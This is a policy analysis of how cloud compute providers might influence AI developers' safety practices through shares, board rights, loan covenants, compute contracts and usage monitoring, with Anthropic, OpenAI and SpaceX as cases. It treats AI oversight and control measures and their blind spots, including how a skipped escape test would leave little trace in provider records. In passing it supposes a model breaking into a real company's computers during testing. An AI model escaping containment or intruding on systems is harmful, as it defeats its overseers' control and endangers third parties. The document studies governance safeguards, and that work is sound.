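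Across the whole sample, companies expanded their assets by 10 per cent in the year before a violation and shrank them by 6 per cent in the year after. The chance that a board forced out the chief executive rose from about 1.5 per cent before the violation to roughly 4 per cent in the quarter after it. More companies also hired specialists in rescuing troubled businesses. Because lenders have no contractual right to dismiss a chief executive, Nini and colleagues infer that lenders also press for changes behind the scenes.

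Shareholders also gained, as cash flow recovered and the shares earned about 5 per cent a year more than comparable ones in the months after a covenant violation. A later study, *Creditor Control Rights and Resource Allocation within Firms*, found that violating companies mostly cut back their less productive sites and side businesses, especially when their main lenders knew the industry. This is encouraging for oversight by compute providers, which understand AI far better than an ordinary bank does.

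The evidence is weakest on causation, since companies break covenants when business is going badly and might have cut spending anyway. Nini and colleagues respond that performance had been declining for a year or more before the violation, while the sharp changes came just after it. They also compared companies with similar accounts on either side of the covenant limits. Their case is fairly convincing for investment and debt, which the lenders' new terms directly restrict, but less so for the departure of chief executives, whom boards might have dismissed anyway.

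A lender has power over a borrower only while the borrower needs it to waive a loan condition, and it uses that power to get repaid. A bank would have little reason to object to a profitable factory that poisoned a river, unless fines or lawsuits threatened the loan. Providers that lend to developers could write safety conditions into their loans, but they would have to want to. The known trigger in Amazon's financing for Anthropic is how much computing capacity Anthropic has reached.

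### Customers that bought into their supplier

ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print circuits onto chips. In 2012 it wanted to speed up the costly development of two kinds of machine, one that uses extreme ultraviolet light to print finer circuits and one that handles larger silicon wafers. Its biggest customers, Intel, TSMC and Samsung, wanted these machines and bought a combined 23 per cent of its shares for €3.85 billion. Mondaq's *ASML establishes customer co-investment program with Intel as first participant customer* reports that Intel could take up to 15 per cent.

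The deal was close to what Amazon and Google have at Anthropic. Large companies that depended on ASML's products held big stakes but had hardly any votes. According to ASML's announcement, Dutch foundations held the shares on the customers' behalf, and a shareholders' agreement allowed votes only in exceptional circumstances. The customers got no exclusive right to the new technology. ASML said the technology would benefit the whole industry, so a rival chipmaker that had invested nothing could buy the same machines.

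ASML passed all €3.85 billion from the share sale on to its other shareholders, so none of it paid for the research. It also merged every 100 of those shareholders' shares into 77, which kept the total number of shares about the same. According to ASML, the three customers separately promised €1.38 billion over five years for research on the new machines. This funding influenced what ASML worked on, while the shares gave the customers part of any resulting profit.

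ASML's announcements describe the terms of the deal but cannot show how much sooner the machines arrived because of it. ASML and its customers wanted the same thing, so the deal also does not show what happens when they disagree. It does show that owners without votes can pay a company to do more of something. A provider could do the same for safety by giving a developer money or free computing time restricted to security research or testing. But nothing in the deal would have let Intel slow ASML down, so it does not show how a provider could get a developer to delay a model's release.

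### The conditions that recur

In the cases where an owner or lender asked for a change and got at least part of it, the request was usually specific, someone could check the result, and the owner or lender had some power beyond complaining.

| Case | Request | How others could check | Source of power | Did the company's owners gain too? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pension funds at polluters | Lower emissions | Tonnes reported to the US environmental regulator | Mostly private persuasion | Unclear |
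| Engine No. 1 at Exxon | Four new directors | Seats won | Votes of much larger shareholders | Many expected to |
| Lenders after a violation | Tighter loan terms, sometimes new managers | Quarterly accounts | Right to demand repayment | Yes, on average |
| Chipmakers at ASML | Faster work on new machines | Machines delivered | Money reserved for research | They expected to |

These cases probably make influence look easier than it is. Researchers and journalists have less to write about when a company refuses an investor's private request. The Exxon campaign became famous partly because such victories are rare.

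To influence AI safety, a provider would first need to make a specific request, such as asking the developer to run the escape test a thousand times before release and have an outside laboratory confirm the results. Amazon could tell whether Anthropic had complied with such a request, whereas "take more care" would give Anthropic nothing definite to do.

Finding a good measure is harder. Covenants rely on accounts that companies must produce anyway, and the US environmental regulator checks the emissions data that Kahn and colleagues used. There is no comparable figure for how dangerous an AI model is. A developer could reach a thousand runs by choosing easy tests, much as a company can lower its emissions by having another company generate its electricity. The most promising measures are probably simple facts, such as whether an outside tester had access for 30 days or whether the developer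 reported a break-in within 72 hours.

Covenants are useful because the typical borrower that breaks one is still healthy, so there is time to repair the business. A clause that gave Amazon new rights would likewise have to take effect before a catastrophe. It could work if it were triggered when a model failed a security test or the developer skipped the test, provided that Amazon found out.

Amazon and Google could rely on allies with votes instead of a trigger, as Engine No. 1 did. They would have to find those allies among Anthropic's other shareholders, and the allies would need enough votes to affect decisions under the company's rules.

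Financial interest limits what large holders and lenders can achieve. Lenders and shareholders both gained when a struggling company stopped wasting money, and many of Exxon's owners wanted better returns as well as a new climate policy. Compute providers and AI developers both have a financial interest in better security, but much less of one in delaying a profitable model.

A clear request, a result that others can check and a shared financial interest would therefore matter whichever route a provider took. The provider would also need a trigger or votes to overcome a refusal. Without either, it could still try persuasion, as the pension funds did, but their 3 per cent took four years, and developers release new models every few months.

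## Votes, board seats and consent rights, and the law that limits them

Engine No. 1 won its seats on Exxon's board because much larger shareholders voted for its nominees. Amazon and Google have no such votes at Anthropic, where seven founders control a majority of the general vote. At OpenAI, a nonprofit chooses the board. Premise 5 is that providers have the rights, leverage and information to be heard on safety. Their formal rights appear weak on the public evidence, but regulators have redacted parts of the contracts that might show otherwise.

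### What each right could do about a skipped test

Consider again the developer that cuts its escape test from a thousand runs to ten before it releases a model.

Shareholders elect directors, approve mergers and charter changes, and pass mostly advisory resolutions, but they do not vote on product tests. A shareholder who objected to shortening a test before a release would have to replace directors at the next annual meeting, perhaps months after the release.

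A director can act sooner by asking for the test results and proposing that the board delay the release, but the proposal fails unless most of the other directors agree. Directors also owe loyalty to the company and all its shareholders, even if one investor nominated them. An Amazon nominee could not lawfully hold back Claude to help Amazon's own models, or freely pass Anthropic's board papers to Amazon.

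A board observer attends meetings and reads the papers but cannot vote. The board can usually ask an observer to leave when it discusses legal advice or a matter where the investor has a conflict of interest. An observer would find out about the shortened test only if the board discussed it.

A consent right is a contract term that bars a company from taking a specified step without the investor's approval. Investors usually ask for consent rights over steps that could reduce the value of their shares, such as selling the company or issuing new shares that get paid first. A clause that required a thousand runs before any release, unless the investor agreed to fewer, would be the most direct tool, because the investor could stop a launch with fewer runs by withholding approval. No public document shows that a provider has such a clause.

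A consultation right lets the investor give its opinion, and an information right lets it see certain documents or get notice of certain decisions. Neither lets the investor block a decision, but a provider that learned on Monday of a release planned for Friday would have four days to object.

Shareholders in a Delaware company have some legal rights even if they have no vote. A shareholder with a proper purpose, such as a well-founded suspicion of wrongdoing, can ask to inspect board minutes and similar records. OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance shareholders' profits, the interests of people the company affects, and the company's stated mission. Shareholders can sue directors who ignore this duty, but other members of the public cannot. Owning $2 million of shares in a listed company is enough to sue. At the offer price, that is about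 24,000 Anthropic shares, far fewer than Amazon owns. But courts accept almost any reasonable balance struck by informed directors who have no conflict of interest, and a lawsuit would take far longer than a launch.

### Anthropic's share classes and its trust

Anthropic has five classes of shares, which NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describes from the company's registration statement.

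| Class | Main holders | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other ordinary shareholders | Yes | One per share |
| N | Amazon, Google and other business partners | Yes | None, except where the law requires one |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | No | Elects and removes a majority of directors |
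| E | Employees other than the founders | No | Limited matters only |

Classes A and N have the same claim on Anthropic's profits, and a Class N share generally becomes a Class A share when its owner sells it to an unrelated buyer. Amazon owns 33.9 per cent of Class N and Google 31.6 per cent, according to Asianet Newsable. Delaware law generally gives a class of shareholders a separate vote on charter changes that would harm that class's rights, so the two companies together could probably block a change that made Class N shares worse. This class vote does not give them a say over testing.

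The founders hold their Class F share through Founder LLC, in which each continuing founder has one vote. Financial Express reports that the Class A shareholders together have the remaining 49.9 per cent of the general vote. Anthropic can issue any number of new Class A shares without reducing the founders' 50.1 per cent. Four of the seven founders can therefore outvote all other shareholders combined. Anyone repeating the Exxon campaign at Anthropic would have to win over four founders, and even then could fill only the minority of board seats that the trust does not control.

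Because of the Class F share, Amazon would gain little even if its own shares had votes. The percentages in Anthropic's filing imply about 7.4 billion Class A shares. If each of Amazon's 1.92 billion shares also had a vote, Amazon would have about 10 per cent of the general vote. The Class F share also limits how much Amazon could improve safety by selling to more public-spirited investors, a possibility that followed from Broccardo and colleagues' model. The buyers would get the same 10 per cent or so, and the founders could still outvote them.

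The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up in 2023, has more power over safety than any provider. It is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company and with experience in fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy. The trust cannot dismiss Anthropic's chief executive itself, but it can replace the directors it has elected, and this new majority could order the missing 990 runs or appoint a new chief executive. Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* names its members as Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

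The trust's power has limits too. Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees hold their Class E votes almost entirely in proportion to the Anthropic shares they have pledged to charity. Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks well suited to corporate governance but not to AI safety. Anthropic's original trust agreement let long-standing shareholders enforce its terms if together they held a large enough stake, but it is unclear whether Amazon's or Google's shares would count towards that stake.

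The founders' majority will end eventually. Once most of the founders have left and the Class F share is gone, directors will serve three-year terms in three groups, so only about a third of the seats will come up for election each year. Amazon and Google would still have no vote.

Ownership caps further restrict Google and Amazon. Court filings from 2025 showed that Google could own no more than 15 per cent of Anthropic and had no vote, board seat or board observer, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Google owns 14 percent of generative AI business Anthropic*. Amazon could have waived its own cap but kept it. Investors often write such caps into convertible notes to stay below a regulatory or accounting threshold. Amazon has not given its reason, but its choice suggests it does not want to own more of Anthropic for now.

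### OpenAI's nonprofit parent

OpenAI reorganised in October 2025 on terms that the attorneys general of Delaware and California accepted. The OpenAI Foundation alone appoints the operating company's directors and can replace them. On safety and security questions, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not its shareholders' profits. A committee of the Foundation can also require safeguards or halt a model's release. That committee could deal with the shortened test directly. Microsoft would have to ask someone else to act, even though its stake after the reorganisation was slightly larger than the Foundation's.

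Before the reorganisation, Britain's merger regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), investigated Microsoft's rights in OpenAI. According to its *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), Microsoft had only the voting rights that typically protect a financial investor. The nonprofit controlled OpenAI's strategy and daily management, and OpenAI decided which models to develop and what research to pursue.

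Microsoft once had a stronger right. Its 2019 and 2021 agreements with OpenAI allowed it to appoint a director to the nonprofit's board. It never did so, and the 2023 agreement left the right out. Microsoft may have seen no need for a director when OpenAI was small, or it may have found private contact more useful. Either way, it left the seat empty for three and a half years, so the right gave it no voice on the board about safety.

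### Rights in private contracts

Providers also have rights under contracts that the public has never seen in full. In October 2022 Google and Anthropic signed a side letter, an agreement that adds terms for one investor, and they last revised it in August 2024. It gave Google the right to consult with and advise Anthropic's managers on significant business issues, according to the CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024). The CMA blacked out its examples of these issues, two further rights, and the names of other investors that had the same or similar consultation rights.

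The CMA learned of Google's rights in April 2024, 18 months after the original letter, and only because it was investigating Amazon's investment in Anthropic. Since a regulator that can legally demand documents went that long without knowing of the letter, other rights may exist that nobody outside the companies knows about.

FTC staff found similar rights in the American inquiry. One partnership gave the provider input on a subject withheld from the published study. At least one gave the provider advance notice of important decisions. The staff also reported that providers differed in how much they had used their rights, and that the rights differed in how much they could affect a developer's daily operations. The staff combined or anonymised many findings to protect business secrets, so readers often cannot tell which provider had which right.

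A provider's notice rights may also fail when they matter most. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 without telling Microsoft beforehand, although Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and the two companies had arranged for their senior leaders to talk regularly.

Providers' information rights are stronger than their decision rights. FTC staff found documents that gave providers direct access to the specifications of advanced models and to the developers' methods for building, testing and deploying them. At least one partnership placed employees of one company in the other's teams, and one company called them "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. An engineer who worked inside a developer for months might well notice that it had cut a test short. But the providers wanted this access mainly to improve their own products. Nothing public shows whether their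 engineers could report a safety problem to anyone at the provider who could act on it.

In at least one partnership, the developer had to keep the models on its partner's cloud as good and as current as those it sold directly. It could not release a new model on its own before launching it through the provider. The provider would therefore know that a release was coming, but not necessarily how the model had performed in tests.

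The table shows the rights that are public.

| Provider and developer | Vote | Director | Observer | Consultation and information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon in Anthropic | None on general matters | None reported | None reported | Details not public |
| Google in Anthropic | None on general matters | None | None in 2025 | Could consult and advise on significant business issues in 2024 |
| Microsoft in OpenAI | Investor protections only, before October 2025 | None; never used its earlier right | Gave up its seat in July 2024 | Disclosure duties and regular contact with senior managers, before October 2025 |

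### How UK merger law treats influence

Competition law is one reason suppliers hold so few formal rights. Merger regulators worry that a large company might buy influence over a rival and use it to weaken competition, so they look at stakes well below 50 per cent. In the United Kingdom, the lowest level of control they can review is "material influence", the ability to significantly affect how a company behaves in its market. The higher levels are de facto control, which means deciding the company's policy in practice, and full legal control.

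The CMA considers several possible sources of material influence. An investor might have enough votes to block important resolutions, which can take less than 25 per cent if many other shareholders don't vote. It might have people on the board. It might supply something the company depends on, or lend the company money and threaten to call in the loan. The CMA may also ask whether the company has become reluctant to pursue some strategies because they would bring it into conflict with the investor. This last kind of influence resembles Admati and Pfleiderer's threat to sell, since it can work without anyone making a demand.

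The three inquiries ended differently. Silicon UK reports that the CMA cleared Amazon's $4 billion investment in Anthropic in September 2024. Two months later, the CMA found that Google did not have material influence over Anthropic. Google had no votes and no board seat, and as far as Anthropic knew, no trustee of the Long-Term Benefit Trust had ever worked for Google. The CMA accepted that consultation rights can in principle give an investor influence, but noted that other investors in Anthropic had them too. It also considered Google's sales of Claude and the compute and funding Google provided to Anthropic, and read many internal documents.

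Microsoft was a closer case. It acknowledged that it had been able to materially influence OpenAI's policy since 2019. The CMA opened its inquiry after Altman's dismissal and return in November 2023, to find out whether that influence had grown into de facto control. In March 2025 the CMA decided that Microsoft had "a high level of material influence" but not control. One important reason was that OpenAI had come to depend less on Microsoft for compute.

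These findings support premise 5 more than the list of Microsoft's formal rights does. Microsoft could not appoint a director and could vote on very little, yet the CMA, which had read internal documents, found that Microsoft's influence was high. The CMA considered Microsoft's supply of compute and its rights to use and sell OpenAI's technology, as well as its shares and governance rights. However, the CMA's legal test concerns commercial policy, such as where OpenAI sells its models, and a company can greatly influence a developer's sales without influencing how it tests its models.

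Material influence is legal, but it allows the CMA to examine a deal if the companies are large enough in the UK. The CMA can then act against the deal if it would substantially reduce competition. The CMA normally has four months after a deal closes or becomes public, so by 2023 it was too late to review the influence Microsoft had acquired in 2019.

A provider therefore takes a risk if it asks for a consent right over releases. A developer's choice of when to launch a model, and with what abilities, is central to how it behaves in the market, so a veto over launches could lead regulators to review again an investment they have already cleared.

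The law is probably only part of the explanation. Microsoft left its right to a director unused in years when no competition authority was investigating the partnership. Anthropic's founders had their own reasons to keep voting power away from investors. The providers could also use commercial contracts to get much of what they wanted, such as cloud customers and access to models.

### US rules on shared directors and active shareholders

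Section 8 of the Clayton Act, a US competition law from 1914, generally bars the same person from being a director or officer of two competing companies. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell models that compete with Claude, so an executive from any of them would have difficulty joining Anthropic's board. The act makes exceptions for small amounts of competition, including when the competing sales are less than 2 per cent of one company's total sales. Amazon is so large that it might qualify if lawyers counted only the sales of its own models, but it would have to show this again as those sales grew.

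Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI for more than three years. He left OpenAI's board in March 2023 to avoid potential conflicts of interest. FTC staff point out the overlap but do not say that it broke the law.

Microsoft got an observer seat at OpenAI after Altman's return and gave it up in July 2024, saying it no longer needed the seat because the new board had made good progress. Press reports cited by FTC staff connected the decision with antitrust scrutiny. Section 8 mentions directors and officers but not observers, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers them, so Microsoft may have concluded that a seat without a vote was not worth the dispute. A company spokesperson said Microsoft would still receive information from OpenAI, and that regular stakeholder meetings would "ensure stronger collaboration across safety and security".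 If the meetings did that, Microsoft lost little influence over safety by giving up the seat. But outsiders can check who sits on a board far more easily than what people discuss in private meetings.

Other US rules impose stricter requirements on active shareholders than on passive ones. A buyer of a large block of voting shares must normally notify the competition authorities and wait before completing the purchase. A buyer is exempt if it ends up with no more than 10 per cent of the votes and does not intend to influence the company's basic business decisions. In 2016, the investment firm ValueAct paid $11 million to settle Justice Department allegations that it had relied on this exemption while planning to influence two oil service companies.

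Securities law similarly distinguishes investors who seek influence from passive ones. An investor with more than 5 per cent of a listed company's voting shares must publish a detailed statement of its plans if it wants to influence control of the company, while a passive investor can file a shorter form. In February 2025, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission said that an investor might lose the right to use the shorter form if it made its support for directors depend on the company meeting a specific demand. BlackRock and Vanguard briefly paused their meetings with companies while they studied the new guidance. Any campaign on AI safety would need large funds like these as allies.

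Non-voting shares largely fall outside both sets of rules. Amazon can call Anthropic's managers about a skipped test without filing anything, but it might have to be more careful if its shares carried votes. Competition law can still apply to non-voting stakes in other ways. The Justice Department once proposed that a court force Google to sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic, but later dropped the proposal.

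Delaware law gives providers another reason to avoid formal power. An ordinary shareholder may vote in its own interest, but a controlling shareholder owes duties to the company and the other shareholders. If it does business with the company, it may have to prove in court that the terms were fair, unless independent directors or the other shareholders approved them. Under a 2025 law, a shareholder without a majority, and without the right to elect most of the board, counts as controlling only if it has at least a third of the votes and real power over management. Amazon is far from meeting that test. But a cloud provider that did control a developer could face a lawsuit over every large compute contract between them, and those contracts are a main reason providers invested.

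### Whether insulation protects safety

Anthropic's structure shields the people who make safety decisions from the influence of people who might profit from rushing. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reported in May 2024 that Anthropic had raised $7 billion in a year, mostly from Amazon and Google, and warned that the company might struggle to keep its AI from becoming dangerous if it could not withstand pressure from them.

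Investors' behaviour in November 2023 supports this view. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, Anthropic's investors and clients repeatedly asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same could happen at Anthropic. They spoke up, as premise 3 predicts, but they wanted to know whether a board might disrupt the business, not whether it could stop a dangerous model. A provider that would lose compute sales from a delay has a similar reason to prefer a board that does not interfere.

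The structure also lets Anthropic give up profit. Anthropic warns in its filing that it may make decisions that conflict with its financial interests, and may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its mission. Without the Class F share, shareholders who disliked such a decision could vote against the directors who do not answer to the trust.

However, the same structure protects the founders when they are wrong. According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, Anthropic warned that the interests of the founders and the trust may differ from those of other shareholders. The founders' wealth depends on how many ordinary shares they own, even though their votes do not. Each has about 240 million Class A shares, including some options and awards, worth about $20 billion at the offer price. They have pledged to give 80 per cent of their equity to charity, which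 would still leave each with some $4 billion. The structure protects them from investors who want a faster launch, but it does not remove their own financial reasons to want one.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who had raised the subject at annual meetings. Those shareholders could not force a change because Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, controls most of the votes. A more responsive board might have acted earlier and harmed fewer children. But these shareholders were ordinary investors who neither sold Meta computing power nor competed with it, so the case supports giving votes to the public more than to a cloud provider such as Amazon.

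Votes or vetoes would also give cloud companies power over developers they compete with. Google could block a Claude release to win customers for Gemini, and would see confidential details of the model while deciding. The CMA similarly feared that control over OpenAI might allow Microsoft to restrict other companies' access to OpenAI's models. Developers would have even more reason to hide test results from providers, which could make oversight worse than it is now.

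Shielding a developer's release decisions from its providers therefore looks more helpful than harmful. But on security, the provider and the developer mostly want the same thing, and a narrow right might serve both without giving the provider much else. For example, Amazon could have the right to call in an outside tester whenever Anthropic skipped an agreed security test. The tester would have to finish within two weeks, send the full results to Anthropic and its trust, and tell Amazon only whether the model had passed. Amazon would learn almost nothing it could use in its own models, and it could not delay Claude for months.

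A regulator would probably find such a clause less troubling than a veto, although it would consider the clause together with Amazon's shares, loans and servers. Getting Anthropic to sign is the harder problem. Amazon has no vote it could use to insist, so it would have to offer something Anthropic wants, such as more computing capacity.

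## Compute contracts as a means of pressure

Amazon could offer Anthropic more computing capacity in return for a safety clause, or withhold capacity until Anthropic agreed to one. Premise 5, that providers can make themselves heard on safety, could therefore be true even of a provider with no shareholder votes. Whether this pressure works depends largely on how well the provider knows what the developer is doing and how easily the developer can rent servers elsewhere.

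### What a provider can withhold

A cloud provider can suspend a customer who breaks its terms of use. In January 2021 Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a social network, over posts that encouraged violence, and Parler was offline for about a month until it found another host. In September 2025, after The Guardian reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft shut off some of the unit's storage and AI services because its terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. Both companies acted over harm to people outside the contract, but only after public criticism, and neither depended on the customer for much of its revenue.

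A cloud provider would find it harder to punish a skipped safety test in this way, because no published contract requires one. If Amazon's terms required a thousand runs of the escape test before a release and Anthropic did ten, Amazon could suspend some of the servers without breaking the contract. Without such a term, suspending them would probably put Amazon in breach and free Anthropic from its purchase commitment. The safety rules that Amazon, Google and Microsoft publish for AI on their clouds mostly cover how customers use a model. They forbid, for example, using it to abuse children, deceive people or get around its safety filters. They appear to leave testing largely to the developer.

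A provider also decides which models to sell. The Financial Times reported in June 2025 that Microsoft planned to add a safety score to the leaderboard its cloud customers use to choose a model. The Verge reported that summer that Microsoft was more cautious about offering xAI's Grok 4 than it had been with the previous version, after its own safety tests went badly. Amazon could likewise keep selling older Claude models but refuse to list a new one until Anthropic finished the test, and unlike a shareholder vote, the refusal would take effect on the day of the release.

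Sales through the providers' clouds made up 47 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, so losing one of these sales channels would hurt, but how much would depend on where the customers went. Suppose Amazon handled half of the cloud sales in the first half of 2026, or about $3.9 billion, and then stopped selling Claude. If a third of those customers gave up Claude and the rest bought it directly from Anthropic, Anthropic would lose $1.3 billion of sales. But it would save about $0.6 billion because it would no longer pay Amazon's fee of about 16 per cent on the $3.9 billion. Its net loss would be roughly $0.7 billion, before any saving on servers, and Amazon would lose the $0.6 billion in fees. On these assumptions, a ban would cost the two companies nearly the same, so Amazon would need a strong reason to impose it.

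The terms of the partnership could make a provider's refusal more powerful. In at least one partnership that FTC staff studied, the developer could not release a model on its own before launching it through the provider. Depending on its exact wording, such a term might let the provider block a model's release everywhere by declining to launch it.

While compute is scarce, a provider can also put a developer at the back of the queue for new servers. Anthropic has complained that the large clouds already do this, though it blames competition, not concern about safety. According to Tom's Hardware, serving paying customers accounted for at most 27 per cent of Anthropic's computing costs in the first half of 2026, while training, research and internal use accounted for at least 66 per cent. Anthropic could therefore lose a fifth of its capacity and still serve all its customers by cutting back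 on research. That might slow the next model, as a provider worried about safety would want, but Anthropic would choose what to cut and could cut safety research.

A provider can change the price or add conditions when a contract is renewed. Amazon's contract with Anthropic runs until 2036, so Amazon will rarely have that chance with the existing commitment, though Anthropic will probably need to buy more before then. Amazon could also offer Anthropic a discount for letting an outside laboratory confirm its tests. A 1 per cent discount on $11 billion of servers a year would save Anthropic $110 million a year. This would avoid a dispute over breach of contract, but Anthropic might earn much more than that by launching early.

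### Providers as intermediaries for governments

The idea that compute providers could police AI developers comes from research on government regulation. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), the fullest early account of the idea, compares compute providers to banks, which must check customers' identities and report suspicious payments, and to airlines, which must check passengers' identities and sometimes refuse to let them board.

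Heim and colleagues proposed that providers protect models from theft, keep records of who uses how much compute, check whether customers' reports to the government are true, and cut off customers who break the rules. A provider could refuse to start a large training run until the developer proved that it had notified the government. It could also slow a customer's access or stop one job instead of closing the whole account.

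Under this plan, the government would write the rules and the provider would only help enforce them, so Amazon's wishes would matter much less than under shareholder oversight. Heim and colleagues also suggested that providers could add safety conditions to their own terms of use without waiting for a law, which is closer to the argument about supplier oversight.

The legal part of the plan has made little progress in the United States. It built on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which called for cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained very capable models. The Commerce Department proposed rules in January 2024 but had not finished them when President Trump revoked the order a year later. A California bill, SB 1047, would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers able to train the most powerful models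 and be able to shut down those customers' machines. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. For now, American providers that want to enforce safety rules on developers must rely mainly on their own contracts.

### What a provider can see

Heim and colleagues interviewed six compute providers and read the privacy policies of other providers to find out what information providers collect. The table shows how their findings apply to the developer that skips most of its escape test.

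| Information | Does the provider have it? | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's identity and payments | Yes | Who is renting the servers |
| Number of chips and hours of use | Yes | The most compute the developer can have used |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes | Whether a large training run is under way |
| How hard each chip is working | Some providers do | The type and size of a job more precisely |
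| Code, data and test results | Not normally, by design | Whether the test ran, how often, and what the model did |

Training a frontier model is hard to hide because it uses tens of thousands of chips steadily for a long time, with regular patterns of traffic between the machines and little traffic to the internet. In one research dataset of more than 3,000 jobs, software distinguished ten kinds of AI model with 95 per cent accuracy using data about how the machines were running. Heim and colleagues warn that such software might be less accurate in a working data centre, where jobs vary more and some customers may disguise what they are doing.

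The escape test would be almost invisible by comparison. If each run used eight chips for an hour, a thousand runs would take 8,000 chip-hours. A cluster of 325,000 chips provides 7.8 million chip-hours a day, so the test would use about 0.1 per cent of one day's capacity. A power meter would not show that Anthropic had stopped after ten runs instead of a thousand. Heim and colleagues state that a provider cannot currently verify whether a customer ran a particular test unless it looks at the customer's code and data.

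A provider could still use timing to spot signs of rushed testing. If a training run ended on Friday and the developer began serving the new model to millions of people on Wednesday, it had at most five days to test the final version. The provider would then have reason to ask about testing, although the developer might have tested earlier versions thoroughly. If the developer trained on Google's chips and served customers from Amazon's, each provider would see only one of the two dates. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to use common reporting standards, so that developers can't avoid detection by splitting work among them.

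Heim and colleagues also describe a technical remedy called confidential computing. The chip runs a job in a sealed area and produces proof of certain facts about it, such as which program ran, without showing the data to the provider. Anthropic could use this to prove that it had run the test a thousand times without revealing the results to a competitor. They expected the method to need more development before it could do this for frontier models.

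As a distributor, however, a provider can take the simpler step of testing the model itself. Amazon could run an escape test on Claude without access to Anthropic's records. It would need the finished model some days before launch and staff who know how to run such tests. It might miss dangers that only the developer's more detailed access would reveal, but it would not have to take Anthropic's word that the model had passed.

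Microsoft was able to act against the Israeli unit with limited information. Its president, Brad Smith, said the company had not looked at the customer's data. Microsoft checked the newspaper's report against its own business records, including how much storage the unit had used in the Netherlands. A provider could check a whistleblower's account of a skipped test in a similar way, but its records would confirm much less because a short test leaves little trace in them.

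### SpaceX's threat to take back its chips

Elon Musk has made the clearest public threat to withhold compute over safety. In May 2026 Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis owned by Musk's company SpaceX, and part of a second site, Colossus II. SpaceX also owns xAI, which makes the rival model Grok. SpaceX has no reported stake in Anthropic, so any pressure it can exert comes from the contract alone.

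Musk wrote on X that he had agreed to the lease after spending time with Anthropic's senior staff, whose efforts to make Claude good for humanity had impressed him. He added that SpaceX reserved the "right to reclaim the compute if their AI engages in actions that harm humanity", as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison.

No published filing is known to contain this condition. Fortune (2026) and Euronews (2026) noted that it was missing from the press release and that nobody had confirmed it was in the contract. The passage Willison (2026) quotes from SpaceX's share prospectus mentions only that either party may end the agreements with 90 days' notice. Press accounts of Anthropic's prospectus also mention a notice period but no harm clause. The contract itself could still contain one, but it does not appear to be public. *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that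 staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission asked SpaceX in May what consideration it had given to filing the agreement.

SpaceX may not need a harm clause, because it can give notice without a reason, but notice is slow. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) sets out the current terms, which the companies have amended since May. Neither side can give the required 90 days' notice until fixed periods end in January and March 2027, so the first contract could end in late April at the earliest and the second in late June. If SpaceX learned in early December 2026 that Anthropic was about to release a dangerous model, it would have to keep supplying chips for more than four months, unless the contract gave it another way out.

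The original lease was shorter, with three fixed months followed by 90 days' notice, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning*. Musk attributed the short term to a possible compute shortage rather than to safety. He said SpaceX had asked for it and might want the chips back "if compute gets super tight", CNA reported. He also said the lease might end or be renewed at a lower, equal or higher price, according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*.

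Musk has not said who would decide whether Claude had harmed humanity. Willison presumes that Musk would, and calls this "a new form of supply chain risk for Anthropic". In February 2026 Musk had called Anthropic's models "misanthropic and evil" and accused them of bias against white people, Asians, heterosexuals and men. A supplier with such views might treat a political disagreement as harm. Musk also sells a competing model, Grok, which has a poor safety record. Euronews reported that it generated at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days early in 2026. The condition is also vague, and it includes no measure of harm, no time to fix a problem and no way to appeal. For instance, nobody has said whether it would cover a Claude model that broke into a real company's computers during a test.

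A workable clause would leave the decision to a third party. For example, SpaceX and Anthropic could name an outside laboratory, and SpaceX could withdraw a tenth of the chips if the laboratory found that Anthropic had released a model without running an agreed test. Anthropic would know what it had to do, and SpaceX could not invoke the clause to help Grok.

A complete cut-off is hard to believe because so much money is at stake. A single customer supplied 34.5 per cent of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The filing calls it "Customer B", and Bloomberg identified it as Anthropic through an unnamed source, according to Infobae's *Anthropic ya es el mayor cliente de SpaceX* (2026). SpaceX had total revenue of $14.58 billion and net profit of $4.4 billion, according to Khaleej Times' *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (2026). Anthropic therefore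 paid about $5 billion, more than SpaceX's net profit. Its payments also made up two-thirds of the AI division's revenue, which was $7.56 billion according to Business Today's *SpaceX’s AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic*.

Anthropic expects its payments to SpaceX to rise to $3.1 billion a month, or $9.3 billion a quarter, once all the chips arrive in December. An analyst cited in *SpaceX-Aktie vor Mega-Rally* put this at 25 to 28 per cent of SpaceX's forecast revenue for early 2027. If SpaceX took the chips back and left them idle, it would lose the full $9.3 billion a quarter and still have to pay for the buildings and machines.

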